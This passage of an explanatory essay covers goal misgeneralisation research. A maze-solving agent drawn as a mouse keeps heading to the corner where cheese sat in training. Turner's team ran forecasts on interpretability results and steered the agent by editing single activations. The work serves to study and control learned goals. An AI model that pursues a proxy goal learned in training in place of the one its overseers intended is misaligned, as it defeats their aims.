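Langosco and colleagues also trained agents, drawn as mice, to find cheese in a maze. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers trained other mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the more likely the mouse was to find cheese in the rest of the maze, though it still relied on location until the region was quite large.

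The AI researcher Alex Turner and a team studied the behaviour and network of one of these mice, which had been trained with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. Before publishing the results, Turner (2023), writing as TurnTrout in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, asked readers to forecast them. Team members had already recorded their own predictions separately to guard against hindsight bias. Turner also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

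The questions relied on the fact that only one direct route connects any two squares in the mazes. Many mazes therefore have a "decision square" where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The mouse's turn there shows which of the two it is heading for, much like the choice at the fork in the Pac-Man example.

Readers had to predict where the mouse would go if the cheese was outside the usual region, and which features of the maze would affect its choice. They also gave probabilities for what the team would find in the network, including whether the team could stop the mouse from seeking cheese without stopping it from reaching the corner, and whether the mouse would have a single goal, several goals that depended on the situation, or something stranger. Another question was how often the mouse's most probable move would lead to the highest value estimate.

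Two readers answered in detail:

| Question | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Where will the mouse go? | To the corner, unless the cheese is within about five squares | To the cheese if it is close enough, otherwise to the corner |
| Can a simple readout halfway through the network locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy? | 60% | 70% |
| Does the mouse plan for a single goal? | "Would be surprising" | 0.5% |
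| Can the team steer the mouse to a range of chosen squares in at least 75% of mazes by changing at most 0.01% of the network's activity values? | 15% | 35% |
| Is such steering impossible? | 75% | 7% |

Reader A had already talked to the team about the results. Reader A tried to ignore this when forecasting, but those answers are still weaker evidence of foresight.

Both readers were broadly right about the behaviour. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The team had the impression that the cheese and the corner each influenced the mouse more in situations that resembled training, such as when the decision square, the cheese and the corner were close together. Reader A had expected only straight-line distance to the cheese to matter, not the length of the route through the maze. That now looks too simple, because the team thought several kinds of distance might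 affect the choice.

The forecasts about steering are harder to score. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that changing a single activity value out of tens of thousands (well under 0.01 percent) could draw the mouse to a nearby target without any retraining. This makes Reader A's 75 percent for "impossible" look too high. But the method worked reliably only for targets in the upper right of the maze, so it may not have met the question's standard. Turner promised to answer all the questions in a later post, and these results settle only some of them.

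The team describes the edit as changing the network's goals while it runs. A more modest interpretation is that the edit changed where the network registered the cheese, not its goal of reaching it. Reader B had anticipated this distinction when estimating the chance that the team could change what the mouse was trying to do without affecting its general skill at mazes. The estimate was only about 12 percent, and it excluded edits that merely changed where the mouse perceived the cheese.

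The mouse's behaviour also doesn't show whether it had one goal or two. A mouse that wanted only cheese, but could not detect it from far away, would go to the cheese when it was near and otherwise try the corner, where cheese had always been. A mouse that pursued both the cheese and the corner could make the same choices. One way to tell them apart would be to start the mouse in the corner, with the cheese far away. A mouse that wanted only cheese should leave to look for it elsewhere, while one that also wanted to be in the corner would have a reason to stay.
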